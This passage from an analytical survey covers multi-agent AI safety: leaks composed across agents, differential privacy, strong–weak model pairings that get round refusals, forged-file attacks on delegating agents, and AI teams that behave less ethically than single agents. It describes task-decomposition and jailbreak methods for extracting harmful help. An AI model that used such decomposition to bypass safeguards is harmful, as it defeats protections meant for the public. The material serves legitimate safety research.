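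Patil and colleagues did this so that a poor plan could not hide a leak. If the questioner failed, either an agent had refused to answer or the questioner had made a mistake following the plan. The results therefore approximate an upper bound on how much a questioner could learn through better planning.

The bound applies only to planning. A stronger model than Qwen3-32B might reword a question after a refusal, or spread its questions across several accounts so that no agent sees the full history. A defense that blocked 90 percent here could block less than that against such a model.

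Testing single answers also misses disclosures that come later in a conversation. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed 970 interactions for up to 20 turns and found that agents disclosed 311 protected values. Only 19 of these came in the first turn, so a one-turn test would have found about 6 percent of them. Another 188 came in the next two turns. The count covers only values that agents disclosed outright and excludes anything an observer could infer by combining answers.

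An observer may be able to learn a private fact without asking an agent anything. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies research agents that read a firm's private documents and search the web. Suppose such an agent searches for severance rules in Ohio, then for how to end a factory lease in Toledo, then for advice on announcing layoffs. Each search is unremarkable, but anyone who sees all three can guess that the firm is closing its Toledo factory. The paper's training method penalizes a search only if it worsens the leak, given the searches before it.

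### How much a chain of agents can reveal

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, describes leaks from combined answers as the kind that step-by-step controls address least. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) examines whether limiting how much each agent in a chain reveals can limit these leaks.

The mutual information $I(O;S)$ measures leakage as the average amount someone learns about $S$ by seeing $O$. It is zero if $O$ and $S$ are independent, and one bit if $O$ answers a yes-or-no question about $S$ whose two answers were equally likely.

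Agent $i$ in a chain of $N$ has private data $S_i$ and passes its output $O_i$ to the next agent. Suppose each agent's output reveals at most $\varepsilon$ about its own data, so $I(O_i;S_i) \le \varepsilon$. Asif and Amiri prove that the amount the final output reveals about all the agents' private data together is then at most

$$\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon + 4\varepsilon + \dots + 2^{N-1}\varepsilon \;=\; (2^N-1)\,\varepsilon.$$

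With five agents and a limit of 0.1 bits each, the bound is 3.1 bits. Asif and Amiri read this as exponential amplification and conclude that limiting each agent separately is not enough.

But the theorem gives only an upper bound, and one step of their own proof leads to a much lower one. Let $G_i$ be the amount that $O_i$ reveals about the private data of the first $i$ agents together, and write $S_{<i}$ for the data of the agents before agent $i$. Then

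$$G_i = I(O_i;S_i) + I(O_i;S_{<i}\mid S_i) \;\le\; \varepsilon + G_{i-1}.$$

The limit on agent $i$ caps the first term at $\varepsilon$. The second term is at most $G_{i-1}$, because anything agent $i$ knows about earlier agents' data must have arrived in the previous message. Adding up the steps gives $G_N \le N\varepsilon$, which is 0.5 bits for the five agents. A chain reaches this total if every agent passes on the message it received unchanged and adds 0.1 bits about its own data.

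So under the theorem's assumptions, limiting what each agent can reveal also limits what the chain can reveal. The chain can reveal up to five times as much as any one agent may, and the firm can allow for that by setting lower limits per agent in longer chains.

The limit assumes that the agents' private data are independent, and that earlier data can influence later agents only through the messages. Without these assumptions, it can fail completely. Suppose the payroll agent and the mail agent share an encryption key. The payroll agent sends an encrypted salary, which reveals nothing to an observer without the key. The mail agent decrypts the salary and publishes it, which reveals nothing about the mail agent's own data. Yet the chain has revealed the whole salary. Real agents often share instructions, memory or documents, which could serve the same purpose as the key.

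Asif and Amiri also trained chains of two to five small language models on medical and financial questions. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the medical questions, estimated leakage per agent averaged 0.49 with two agents, 0.70 with three, 0.90 with four and 1.05 with five. They present this as support for the theorem. However, the theorem assumes that each agent's leakage stays within a fixed limit, and it concerns the total leakage in the final output. In the experiment, leakage per agent rose fairly steadily, and they did not measure the total.

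The proposed remedy penalizes each agent during training for revealing its own private data. In the five-agent chain, this reduced average leakage from 1.05 to 0.14. The failure rate of an attacker trying to infer the private data rose from 21 to 70 percent, while the share of benign questions answered correctly fell from 87 to 81 percent. Penalizing agents individually makes sense if leakage adds up across agents, but it is an odd choice if limits on individual agents cannot control the total.

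The theorem also applies only to an observer who sees the chain's final output. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark with 1,000 scenarios, checks the messages between agents and their shared memory as well. It found that checking only the final outputs misses most privacy violations.

### A privacy loss that adds up

Anyone can check whether a table is k-anonymous by looking at it, but the table does not show how the publisher chose it. A hospital could prepare two 4-anonymous tables and publish one if Dana has cancer and the other if she doesn't. Anyone who knew this rule could tell from the published table whether she has cancer.

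Differential privacy avoids this problem because it is a property of the procedure that produces the output. A randomized procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in only one person's record, and any set $E$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in E].$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, changing that person's record barely changes the probability of any output. Publishers usually achieve this by adding random noise. For example, a standard method for publishing the number of asthma patients with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ moves the count up or down by 2 on average.

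Suppose each hospital publishes a noisy count with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Changing Dana's record changes the probability of either count by a factor of at most $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. The hospitals draw their noise separately, so the factors multiply:

$$e^{0.5} \times e^{0.5} = e^{1} \approx 2.72.$$

The two releases together are therefore differentially private with $\varepsilon = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. Suppose the neighbor initially thinks there is a 25 percent chance that Dana has asthma. One count can raise that to at most 35 percent, and both to at most 48 percent, even if the neighbor knows every other patient's record. With the two k-anonymous tables, the neighbor went from 25 percent to certainty.

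NIST, the US standards agency, calls this addition rule one of the method's two "superpowers" in its slides. It also publishes *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). Two releases that each have a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.5$ together have only $\varepsilon = 1$, so strictly speaking the original guarantee does not compose. However, the publisher can calculate the weaker combined guarantee in advance.

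The rule has conditions:

- **Every release must be differentially private.** If either hospital also publishes an ordinary table of diagnoses, the sum no longer limits what readers can learn.
- **Each release needs its own noise.** Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, states the rule for independent analyses. If a hospital published its count plus some noise and then the same count minus the same noise, each figure would be private alone, but their average would be the exact count.
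- **The total must have a limit if analysts set the privacy levels as they go.** The usual theorem assumes that they fix every $\varepsilon$ in advance, as *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) explains. If they don't, the guarantee still holds provided that the sum can never exceed the chosen limit, according to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022).

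*Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* (2023) proves that the bound does not worsen when analysts choose later questions after seeing earlier answers. If a patient appears in only one hospital's data, their privacy loss is only the 0.5 from that hospital's release.

Adding up the $\varepsilon$ values overestimates the privacy loss when there are many releases. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) explains that if the publisher accepts a small extra term $\delta$ on the right-hand side of the definition, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases. For a hundred releases with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each, simple addition gives 10, while a standard version of the tighter bound gives about 6.3 with $\delta$ at one in a million.

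The sum is correct even if the two hospitals don't coordinate, but they need to coordinate to keep it below a limit. Within one organization, somebody has to keep a record of every release. *DPolicy* (2025) describes a system for managing this cumulative risk.

### Why most safety properties have no such rule

The privacy losses from separate releases can be added because differential privacy bounds each loss regardless of nearly anything else an observer might know, including the other releases. The bound doesn't cover an observer who knows the noise, so each release needs its own noise.

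Alabi and Nuradha (2026), in *When Does Quantum Differential Privacy Compose?*, construct two quantum outputs that each reveal nothing about the input but together identify it with certainty. They attribute the failure to quantum measurement, because in the non-quantum case privacy loss is a single number and all the outcomes have a joint probability. But the office agents with the shared coin failed in the same way with two ordinary bits, so correlated outputs are enough to cause the failure.

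A budget like this does not work for most forbidden goals. If a conjunctive rule needs two capabilities, each adds no risk alone, so the sum of their risks is zero and misses the danger of having both. A designer could instead score each capability by the worst it could do in combination with any others, but then permission to read the salary files would use up the whole budget by itself. A hospital can reduce the privacy loss from a count by adding noise, but there is no obvious equivalent for permission to send email, which an agent either has or lacks.

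For ordinary failures, adding the agents' individual failure rates gives an upper limit on how often any of them fails. If one agent breaks its own rules in at most 1 percent of runs and another in at most 2 percent, then one or both break their rules in at most 3 percent of runs. This holds even if their errors are related, provided the rates were measured with the agents connected. But the sum doesn't limit how often leaks like the original payroll leak occur, because neither agent broke a rule in that case.

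Differential privacy also can't cover everything agents do with private data. When an agent looks up the name for a customer number, changing that customer's record changes the answer with certainty, so no finite $\varepsilon$ applies. Adding enough noise to protect the customer would make the answer useless. Training a model with differential privacy doesn't help, because it protects the training records, not the tables an agent reads later. The agents in Patil and colleagues' experiment could have used a shared privacy budget to report how many customers bought blood pressure monitors. For questions about John, they would still have to decide which facts the questioner may combine.

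## A strong model paired with a weaker one

A strong model may be safe because it refuses harmful requests that it has the skill to carry out, while a weaker model may be safe because it lacks the skill, even though it would agree to try. The first safeguard works only if the strong model recognizes what it is helping with, and the second only if nobody supplies the missing skill. Someone with access to both models can defeat both safeguards if the strong model will do the difficult but harmless-looking parts of a harmful task and the weaker model will do the rest.

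In Spera's terms, the harm follows a conjunctive rule because it requires both skill, which the strong model has, and willingness, which the weaker model has. The rule fits this case imperfectly, since the strong model applies its skill only to requests that look harmless. If the difficult part of a task is plainly harmful by itself, the strong model can still refuse it.

### Refusal in one model, inability in the other

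Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this with requests for code that contained a deliberate security flaw. They had Claude 3 Opus generate 100 programming problems and three possible flaws for each, for 300 examples in total. An attempt counted as a success if the code worked and contained the flaw.

Dividing a task can make it easier even for one model, so the experiment needed a control. In the control, a single model did every part of the divided task. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the weaker models:

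| Weaker model | Direct request | Every part alone | Paired with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone because it refused every time. Llama 2 70B's low score on direct requests is harder to interpret because it refused 46 percent of them. But in the control it refused only 3 percent and still succeeded in only 3.3 percent, so its low score was mostly due to a lack of skill. When Opus supplied that skill, the pair succeeded in about 43 percent of cases.

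Mistral 7B and Mixtral succeeded about a quarter of the time on their own, so they were not safe to begin with, and pairing them with another model doesn't show two safe models becoming unsafe together. Pairing Mixtral with Claude 3 Opus raised its success rate by only 6 percentage points, and pairing it with the smaller Claude 3 Haiku did not raise it.

Llama 2 13B gained little because it refused about 84 percent of the time even when paired with Opus. As with the payroll leak, one member that refuses reliably is enough to keep the pair safe. But anyone can download these weaker models and train most of the refusals out of them.

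GPT-4 graded the code, which some of the researchers found hard to judge without such help. If GPT-4 mistook plausible code for working code, the true figure could be well below 43 percent. The difference between 3 and 43 percent is more trustworthy, because Llama 2 70B wrote the final code in both conditions and the same grader judged it. In a separate test on explicit images, the researchers graded the images themselves without knowing which system had made each one. On one set of 100 prompts, the pair succeeded 30 percent of the time, while neither model alone exceeded 2 percent.

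In another test, models wrote messages to change a simulated person's opinion of a politician. Mistral 7B succeeded 47 percent of the time on direct requests and 72 percent when paired with Opus. In the control, where Mistral 7B did every part of the divided task itself, it succeeded 68 percent of the time, so dividing the task accounted for 21 of the 25 percentage points gained.

### Harder questions

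If a strong model will do the whole task when asked, a user doesn't need the weak one. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to the 2024 study in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They point out that strong models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do not refuse the study's published example tasks. They built a benchmark of 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. Several strong models with fewer restrictions had to agree on each answer, and this agreement stands in for correctness because no expert set the answers.

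GPT-5 answered 1 percent of these questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, could consult GPT-5 on smaller questions, the pair got 51 percent right. The 50-point difference overstates the gain, because refusals count as wrong answers and guessing among four options would score about 25 percent. Qwen scored between 28 and 33 percent when it did every part alone, so access to GPT-5 added about 20 points.

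GPT-5 refused about half of the smaller questions, so its safeguards worked part of the time. The most successful jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into answering a request it would normally refuse) got GPT-5 to answer 19 percent of the questions, far fewer than the pair answered. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, the best jailbreak got answers to 89 percent of the questions, compared with 82 percent for the pair and 65 percent when the model was asked directly.

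Gains were smaller on a set of 15 cybersecurity questions. Brown and colleagues say this is partly because the strong models refused far fewer of these questions and so already answered many when asked directly. With so few questions, one answer changes the score by almost 7 percentage points.

The weaker partner must also do poorly alone for the comparison to test safety by inability. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, got 73 percent of the biology questions right alone and 73 percent with help from GPT-5. Pairing added nothing because the model already had most of the knowledge. Safety by inability can therefore disappear when somebody releases a better open model, even if nobody combines it with anything.

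### Tests on models from 2026

Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as the strong models. The weaker partners were four open models whose refusals had already been removed. The team selected security challenges from two benchmarks, CyBench and BountyBench, that met three conditions. The strong model could solve the challenge, it refused under a stricter policy that the researchers added, and the weaker model failed three times with the same supporting software but no one to consult. The table shows how many of the selected challenges the weaker model then solved with help:

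| Weaker model | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

Access to a strong model is not enough for a weaker model to succeed. On one BountyBench task, Gemma-4-31B solved the problem with three consultations. Muse-Glimmer-30B, which is about the same size, consulted Opus 4.8 between 18 and 27 times per attempt and failed every time. It kept asking Opus about files that only Muse-Glimmer could open. The weaker model needs some skill to identify what it is missing and use the answers, so the rule has to account for that skill too.

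These figures do not measure how well the companies' own safeguards work. Without the added policy, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of CyBench's 43 challenges when asked directly and Opus 4.8 solved 25, so a real user would often not have needed a weaker model. The sets are small, and some of the recoveries may be luck. A model that solves a task once in five attempts has a 51 percent chance of failing three times in a row. If it does, it has a 49 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the next three attempts. The team did not give the weaker models a second round of unassisted attempts for comparison, though 8 of 14 and 7 of 9 are probably too many for luck alone.

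Their test on harmful biology requests separates the strong model's contribution from that of the supporting software. A language model graded each response out of 100. Gemma-4-31B averaged 62 alone, 75 with the software and 83 when it could also consult a strong model. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the software rather than the pairing. The scores measure the quality of the text, not whether anyone could carry out what it describes.

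Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, kept the weaker model fixed and changed only the model that answered its questions. They used 600 harmful aims and had four language models judge which of two combined results would help more with the aim. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, larger answering models could produce more harmful results. Refusals also mattered. DeepSeek-Chat, which refused 11 percent of the questions outright, added comparatively little to the pair's results. GPT-5.2 refused only 2 percent outright and partially refused another 19 percent, but these partial refusals often still contained something useful. The models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of refusing.

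The same paper gives a theorem about scale. Let $R$ be the probability that a model's answers to $k$ harmless-looking questions yield a forbidden result when someone combines them, and let $R^*$ be the same probability for a perfect imitator of the training data. If $\Delta$ is the model's average excess loss per answer, meaning how much worse it predicts answers than the perfect imitator does, then

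$$|R - R^*| \;\le\; \sqrt{k\Delta/2}.$$

Liao and colleagues take this to mean that better models come closer to whatever risk is latent in their training data. The bound is correct but probably too loose to constrain real models much. Loss adds up over the words of an answer, so an excess of 0.01 per word gives $\Delta = 2$ for an answer of 200 words. With five answers, the right-hand side is about 2.2, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The bound also limits the difference in both directions, so it doesn't imply that risk rises with scale.

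A company that runs a strong model can respond by judging each user's requests together. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, it ranked a randomly chosen harmful user above a harmless one 86 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent when it ranked single requests. But at a setting that caught 90 percent of the harmful cases, only 13 to 19 percent of its flags were correct. The company must also be able to link a user's requests, which it may not be able to do if the user spreads them across several accounts or companies.

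### A strong agent that relies on a weaker reader

A pair can also go wrong when its owner wants nothing harmful. Suppose the payroll agent has to answer a question from a folder of records. It can read the records itself, or save money by relying on a cheaper sub-agent's summary. If it relies on the summary and someone has planted a forged record, only the sub-agent sees the forgery, which a careful payroll agent might have spotted.

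Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested such pairs in Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI. They used 180 two-choice questions about short fictional passages, so no model could know the answers beforehand. The folder always contained the genuine record, alongside forgeries that supported the wrong answer. An error counted only if the agent had answered correctly when there were no forgeries.

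In the condition with the clearest contrast, the researchers planted several forged documents at once. Claude Opus 5 made 1 error in 180 when it read the files itself. It made 75 when it relied on a summary from Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model. Haiku 4.5 made 136 when it read the files and answered alone.

In one control, a second copy of Opus 5 did the reading and the pair made no errors, so handing over the work was not enough to cause the failures. Teams of equally strong agents can still fail in other ways. In another control, Haiku read a folder without forgeries and Opus 5 again made no errors, so Haiku's summaries were good enough to answer from when the files were genuine. The researchers' simpler test program gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.6 made 4 errors in 180 when a copy of itself did the reading, and between 98 and 148 with each of three weaker models.

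The summaries show part of what went wrong. When Opus 5 read the files, it pointed out signs of forgery in all 180 trials. Haiku's summaries mentioned them in only 96. Opus then made 54 errors after the 84 summaries that left the signs out, and 21 after the 96 that included them:

$$\underbrace{54}_{\text{warning lost}} + \underbrace{21}_{\text{warning kept}} = 75.$$

Most, but not all, of the errors occurred when the warning was lost. In 21 cases Opus received the warning and still accepted the false claim, which it almost never did after reading the files itself. The link between lost warnings and errors is also only a correlation. With another kind of forgery, Haiku's summaries left out the signs even more often, yet the pair made far fewer errors, and the omissions did not reliably predict which questions the pair got wrong.

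Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation removes the occasion to check. Opus 5 averaged 6.3 steps with its tools when it read the files itself and 3.2 when it delegated. They have not tested this idea by holding delegation fixed and forcing or forbidding a check. They also took away Opus 5's own file tools to make sure it delegated, which made checking harder than it might be in ordinary use.

### Is a system only as safe as its weakest agent?

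Wang and Mannby conclude that a system of agents is only as safe as its weakest member. Read literally, this means a pair should fail about as often as its weaker agent does alone. Their results support this in some conditions and contradict it in others. Each cell below gives errors out of 180, each letter stands for one kind of forgery, and a dash means they did not run the test.

| Product and forgery | Strong agent alone | Strong agent with weaker reader | Weaker reader alone |
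|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, A | 1 | 75 | 136 |
| Claude Code, B | 1 | 20 | 22 |
| Codex, B | 0 | 44 | 58 |
| Claude Code, C | 31 | 128 | – |
| Codex, A | 99 | 122 | – |
| Codex, C | 172 | 180 | – |
| Claude Code, D | 175 | 173 | – |
| Codex, E | 0 | 0 | – |

With forgery B in Claude Code, the pair and the weaker reader made nearly the same number of errors. With forgery A, the pair was safer than the weaker reader, failing on 42 percent of the questions compared with 76 percent.

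Even where the totals are close, the pair does not simply repeat the weaker reader's mistakes. With forgery A, the pair failed on 57 of the 136 questions that Haiku had missed alone (42 percent) and on 18 of the 44 that Haiku had answered correctly (41 percent), so Haiku's result on a question did not help predict the pair's. Some of this is noise, since repeated runs on the same question disagreed 13 percent of the time. Haiku also had a different job in the pair, where it summarized the files for Opus, than it had alone, where it chose between two answers.

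In several other conditions, the strong agent failed even when working alone. With forgery D, Opus 5 made 175 errors alone and 173 with a weaker reader, so a firm would gain nothing by replacing the weaker reader. The paper's headline figure of two errors in 1,080 trials by strong agents reading for themselves excludes these conditions. Delegation did harm in the intermediate cases, where the strong agent would usually have caught the forgery but the weaker one often missed it.

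Which agent is weakest can also depend on the attack. In simulated exchanges with 18 models, those that were harder to fool with forged documents tended to give in more easily to another agent's unsupported claim. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the false answer in every trial with a forged document and in none with an unsupported claim. Llama-3.1-8B accepted it in 8 percent of trials with a forged document and 51 percent with an unsupported claim.

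The slogan fits best when the last agent in a chain has only a report to rely on. In another simulation, an attacker first misled a worker agent, which then reported its conclusion to one of five stronger models. When the worker had been fooled, the stronger model repeated the error in 751 of 757 trials. The stronger models made no errors in 780 trials when the researchers also gave them the original record, although the attacker had misled the workers just as often.

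A pair shows a failure of composition only if each model is safe on its own. Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus meet this condition, since each produced almost no flawed code alone. Haiku 4.5 made 136 errors by itself, so its pairing with Opus 5 does not show a failure of composition. The mistake in that case is to test only the stronger agent and apply its score to the pair. Testing Haiku too would have revealed the problem, though not how often the pair would fail.

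### How the safeguards were bypassed

Claude 3 Opus still refused harmful requests when Jones and colleagues paired it with Llama 2 70B, and it was no more willing to write flawed code. But the harmful step went to Llama, so Opus received no request it would refuse. Opus 5 was no worse at spotting forgeries when paired with Haiku, but the forged files went to Haiku, and Opus 5 could examine only what Haiku reported.

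Both are assumption gaps. The refusal test relied on the strong model receiving the harmful request, and the careful-reading test relied on it receiving the original files. Each safeguard still worked on the inputs it was tested on, but in this arrangement the strong model didn't receive them.

The two gaps differ in how easily someone can close them. A user who wants flawed code controls the weaker model and has reason to keep the harmful step away from the strong one. The company behind the strong model can refuse more of the harmless-looking requests, but it would then refuse more legitimate ones too, and it cannot see what the weaker model does with the answers.

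A firm that wants correct answers from its files controls both agents and can show the strong one the original evidence. In a small test by Wang and Mannby, the pair made 15 errors on 40 questions. Adding a checker that made the sub-agent quote the original record reduced the errors to 3, and a checker told only that the files might be unreliable reduced them to 1. With only 40 questions, the difference between 3 and 1 is weak evidence that the second checker is better. The strong agent made no errors when it was instructed to read the record itself. These fixes use up some of the money that delegation saves, and a checker warned about unreliable files might also reject genuine corrections, which the error counts would not show. The firm may need no special remedy where checking is easy. The attack did not work in a code repository, where an agent could verify a claim with a single search.

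## Teams of aligned agents compared with one agent

A firm can avoid weak partners by running all its agents on the same well-behaved model. Each agent may be able to do harm but would normally choose not to, so safety depends on how the agents behave. Two 2026 studies with several authors in common compared a single agent with a team running on the same model, using the same tasks. The teams often behaved worse, though the difference ranged from almost nothing to more than half the scale.

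### Twelve tasks with a built-in conflict

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethical guidelines. Ten went to a consultancy of AI agents, who acted as managers, specialists and interns and emailed one another while a communications director wrote a proposal for the client. The researchers based the clients' requests on cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies. In one request, a bank wants higher lending profits and notes that its most profitable customers include poorer households and minority communities that keep refinancing their loans. A single agent refused to target these customers and proposed fairer loans and financial education instead. The consultancy proposed finding them by zip code and keeping records to defend the practice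 to regulators.

The other two tasks went to a software team, where a project manager divided the work among coders who approved one another's code. One task was to write a program that recommends 50 news articles from a collection where misinformation tends to attract more views. The other was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

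Seven language models graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, using an ethics rubric adapted from the constitution that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. For the software tasks, the researchers ran the finished programs on new data and measured the results directly. They rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1. With Claude Opus 4.1, the team's average differed from the single agent's as follows:

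| Task | Business score | Ethics score |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 |

Single agents refused more often, and refusals scored near the top for ethics, but this explains only part of the consultancy gap. On the original scale of 1 to 7, the gap was 2.92 points with refusals and 2.27 without them. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them also scored the single agents higher, at 0.72 against 0.38. The models scored the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. Only one person rated each proposal, so agreement between raters is unknown.

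The two columns are partly the same finding, because the software goals conflict by design and a proposal loses points on the business rubric if it replaces the client's problem with a more ethical one. An agent that gives less weight to ethics therefore tends to gain on one scale and lose on the other. The teams chose a different tradeoff, which does not mean they would do better on business tasks with no ethical stakes.

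The gap also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank to 0.05 in the consultancy and 0.01 on the sepsis task but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no clear gap with two OpenAI models, but these are weak tests because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to format their emails correctly.

### How the gap varies between tasks

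In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) repeated the tasks with five Claude models and looked for ways to close the gap. Their software team had one project manager and eight coders, who could not message one another.

In their version of the sepsis task, treatment costs \$4,000 and discharge costs \$500. The program should catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and cost at most \$1,000 per patient on average. If it treats $T$ of the 100 test patients, the budget requires

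$$\frac{4000\,T + 500\,(100 - T)}{100} \le 1000, \quad\text{so}\quad T \le 14.$$

But 28 of these patients have sepsis, so a program that stays within the budget must miss at least half of them. Catching 27 would cost at least \$1,445 per patient. The agents therefore have to choose which goal to sacrifice.

The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases treated or, on the news task, the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how many points the team scored below a single agent:

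| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A firm that tested Sonnet 4.6 only on the sepsis task would wrongly conclude that its teams were as safe as a single agent, because they were less safe on the news task. Opus 4.1 showed a gap of about 15 points on the sepsis task in the earlier study but only 5 here, so the way a team is organized probably matters too.

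### When nobody owns the whole system

One run by Shen and colleagues shows how a team can miss a goal its members know about. An agent on the news task wrote in the documentation that the program would minimize misinformation, but another agent's ranking code gave articles higher priority the more likely they were to be misinformation. As a result, 88 percent of the recommended articles were misinformation, compared with 20 percent for a single agent. This looks more like an error than a decision to put profit first, and anyone who ran the whole program and checked the results could have found it.

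In the consultancy, some agents did object to unethical plans. Colleagues with narrow assignments ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

Social psychologists call this kind of failure diffusion of responsibility. Each agent does its own part, and none takes responsibility for how the parts work together. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for it by having a language model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, whether any noticed that it was failing patients, and whether any tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three were less common in teams than in runs with one agent, even though any of a team's nine agents could have done them.

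Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting for whether anyone had tested, noticed and tried to fix the problem reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so diffusion of responsibility could account for about 84 percent of the gap. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the gap by 16 percent, which could be due to chance, so most of that gap is unexplained.

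The sepsis figure does not prove a cause either, because the researchers decided which runs used a team but did not control whether agents tested or fixed anything. Also, an agent can detect harm only if the program is harmful when the agent checks it. The model that read the transcripts had each run's final result in advance, which could have biased its findings, although it had to support every positive finding with a quotation.

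An agent that keeps to its own task is not necessarily misbehaving. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrote other people's files without permission could also cause harm. The failure is another assumption gap, because the single agent behaved well when it was responsible for the whole task, but each coder was responsible for only one module.

### A safety lead and a written specification

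The most reliable repair had two parts. The project manager wrote a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe, and gave it to every coder. The manager also made one coder the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in points:

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
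|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

On the sepsis task, teams with the lead alone matched a single agent on average, though not with every model. The lead recovered 23 of the 36 points with Opus 4.7 and made no difference with Opus 4.1. On the news task, the lead alone had little effect, and the full repair recovered about two-thirds of the gap. In the consultancy, where Opus 4.1 had a clear gap, an ethics lead with authority over the team raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's, and adding the document raised it further.

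A team that scores higher than a single agent is not always better, because a program that treats every patient gets a perfect sepsis score, at a cost of \$4,000 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore also tested a single agent whose prompt had two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety. The teams with a lead and a document were about as cautious on the sepsis task as that agent.

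Several similar instructions did not reliably work. Neither telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system nor requiring coders to report concerns to the project manager closed the gap. Responsibility seems to help most when one agent has both the responsibility and the authority to act. The study covers only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

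A lead also helped in an experiment on performance rather than ethics. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested teams of 4 to 16 agents, each serving a different researcher, that shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, compared with 64 percent for one agent serving everyone. Teams of Claude models with a lead did better than teams without one at every size. But in a related task, where agents competed to get their code into a release, Opus 5 teams did about as well without a lead as with one if every agent knew the order of priority.

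### Rival explanations

A team differs from a single agent in more ways than the number of agents, and the experiments control for some of these differences better than others.

A coding agent learns about the original task only through messages and shared files. As with private data in a chain of agents, it can't pass on more about the task than it received. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses this limit to argue that dividing a task among agents can lose information.

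The safety document, which restored the missing information about the safety goal, produced a 15-point gain on the sepsis task, compared with 26 points for the lead. Lost context may therefore explain part of the gap, but the document may also have worked simply by making the coders more cautious.

In a clinic experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, agents had to book urgent patients, and the facts about each patient arrived over several calls. Opus 5 succeeded 85 percent of the time when one agent handled every call and 70 percent when each caller had a separate agent. In 80 percent of the team's failures, some agent had all the facts by the end, and in 57 percent the agent that last acted for the patient had them. Most of these failures therefore can't be due to missing information alone. With Sonnet 5, some agent had all the facts in only 47 percent of the team's failures, so missing information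 probably mattered more.

Models might behave worse because they have been asked to play consultants. Shen and colleagues also gave the single agent the list of roles and asked it to simulate the team's discussion, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation. It doesn't rule out an effect of giving an agent only one narrow role. But that effect would be part of the diffusion-of-responsibility explanation, not an alternative to it, because assigning narrow roles is also how responsibility gets divided.

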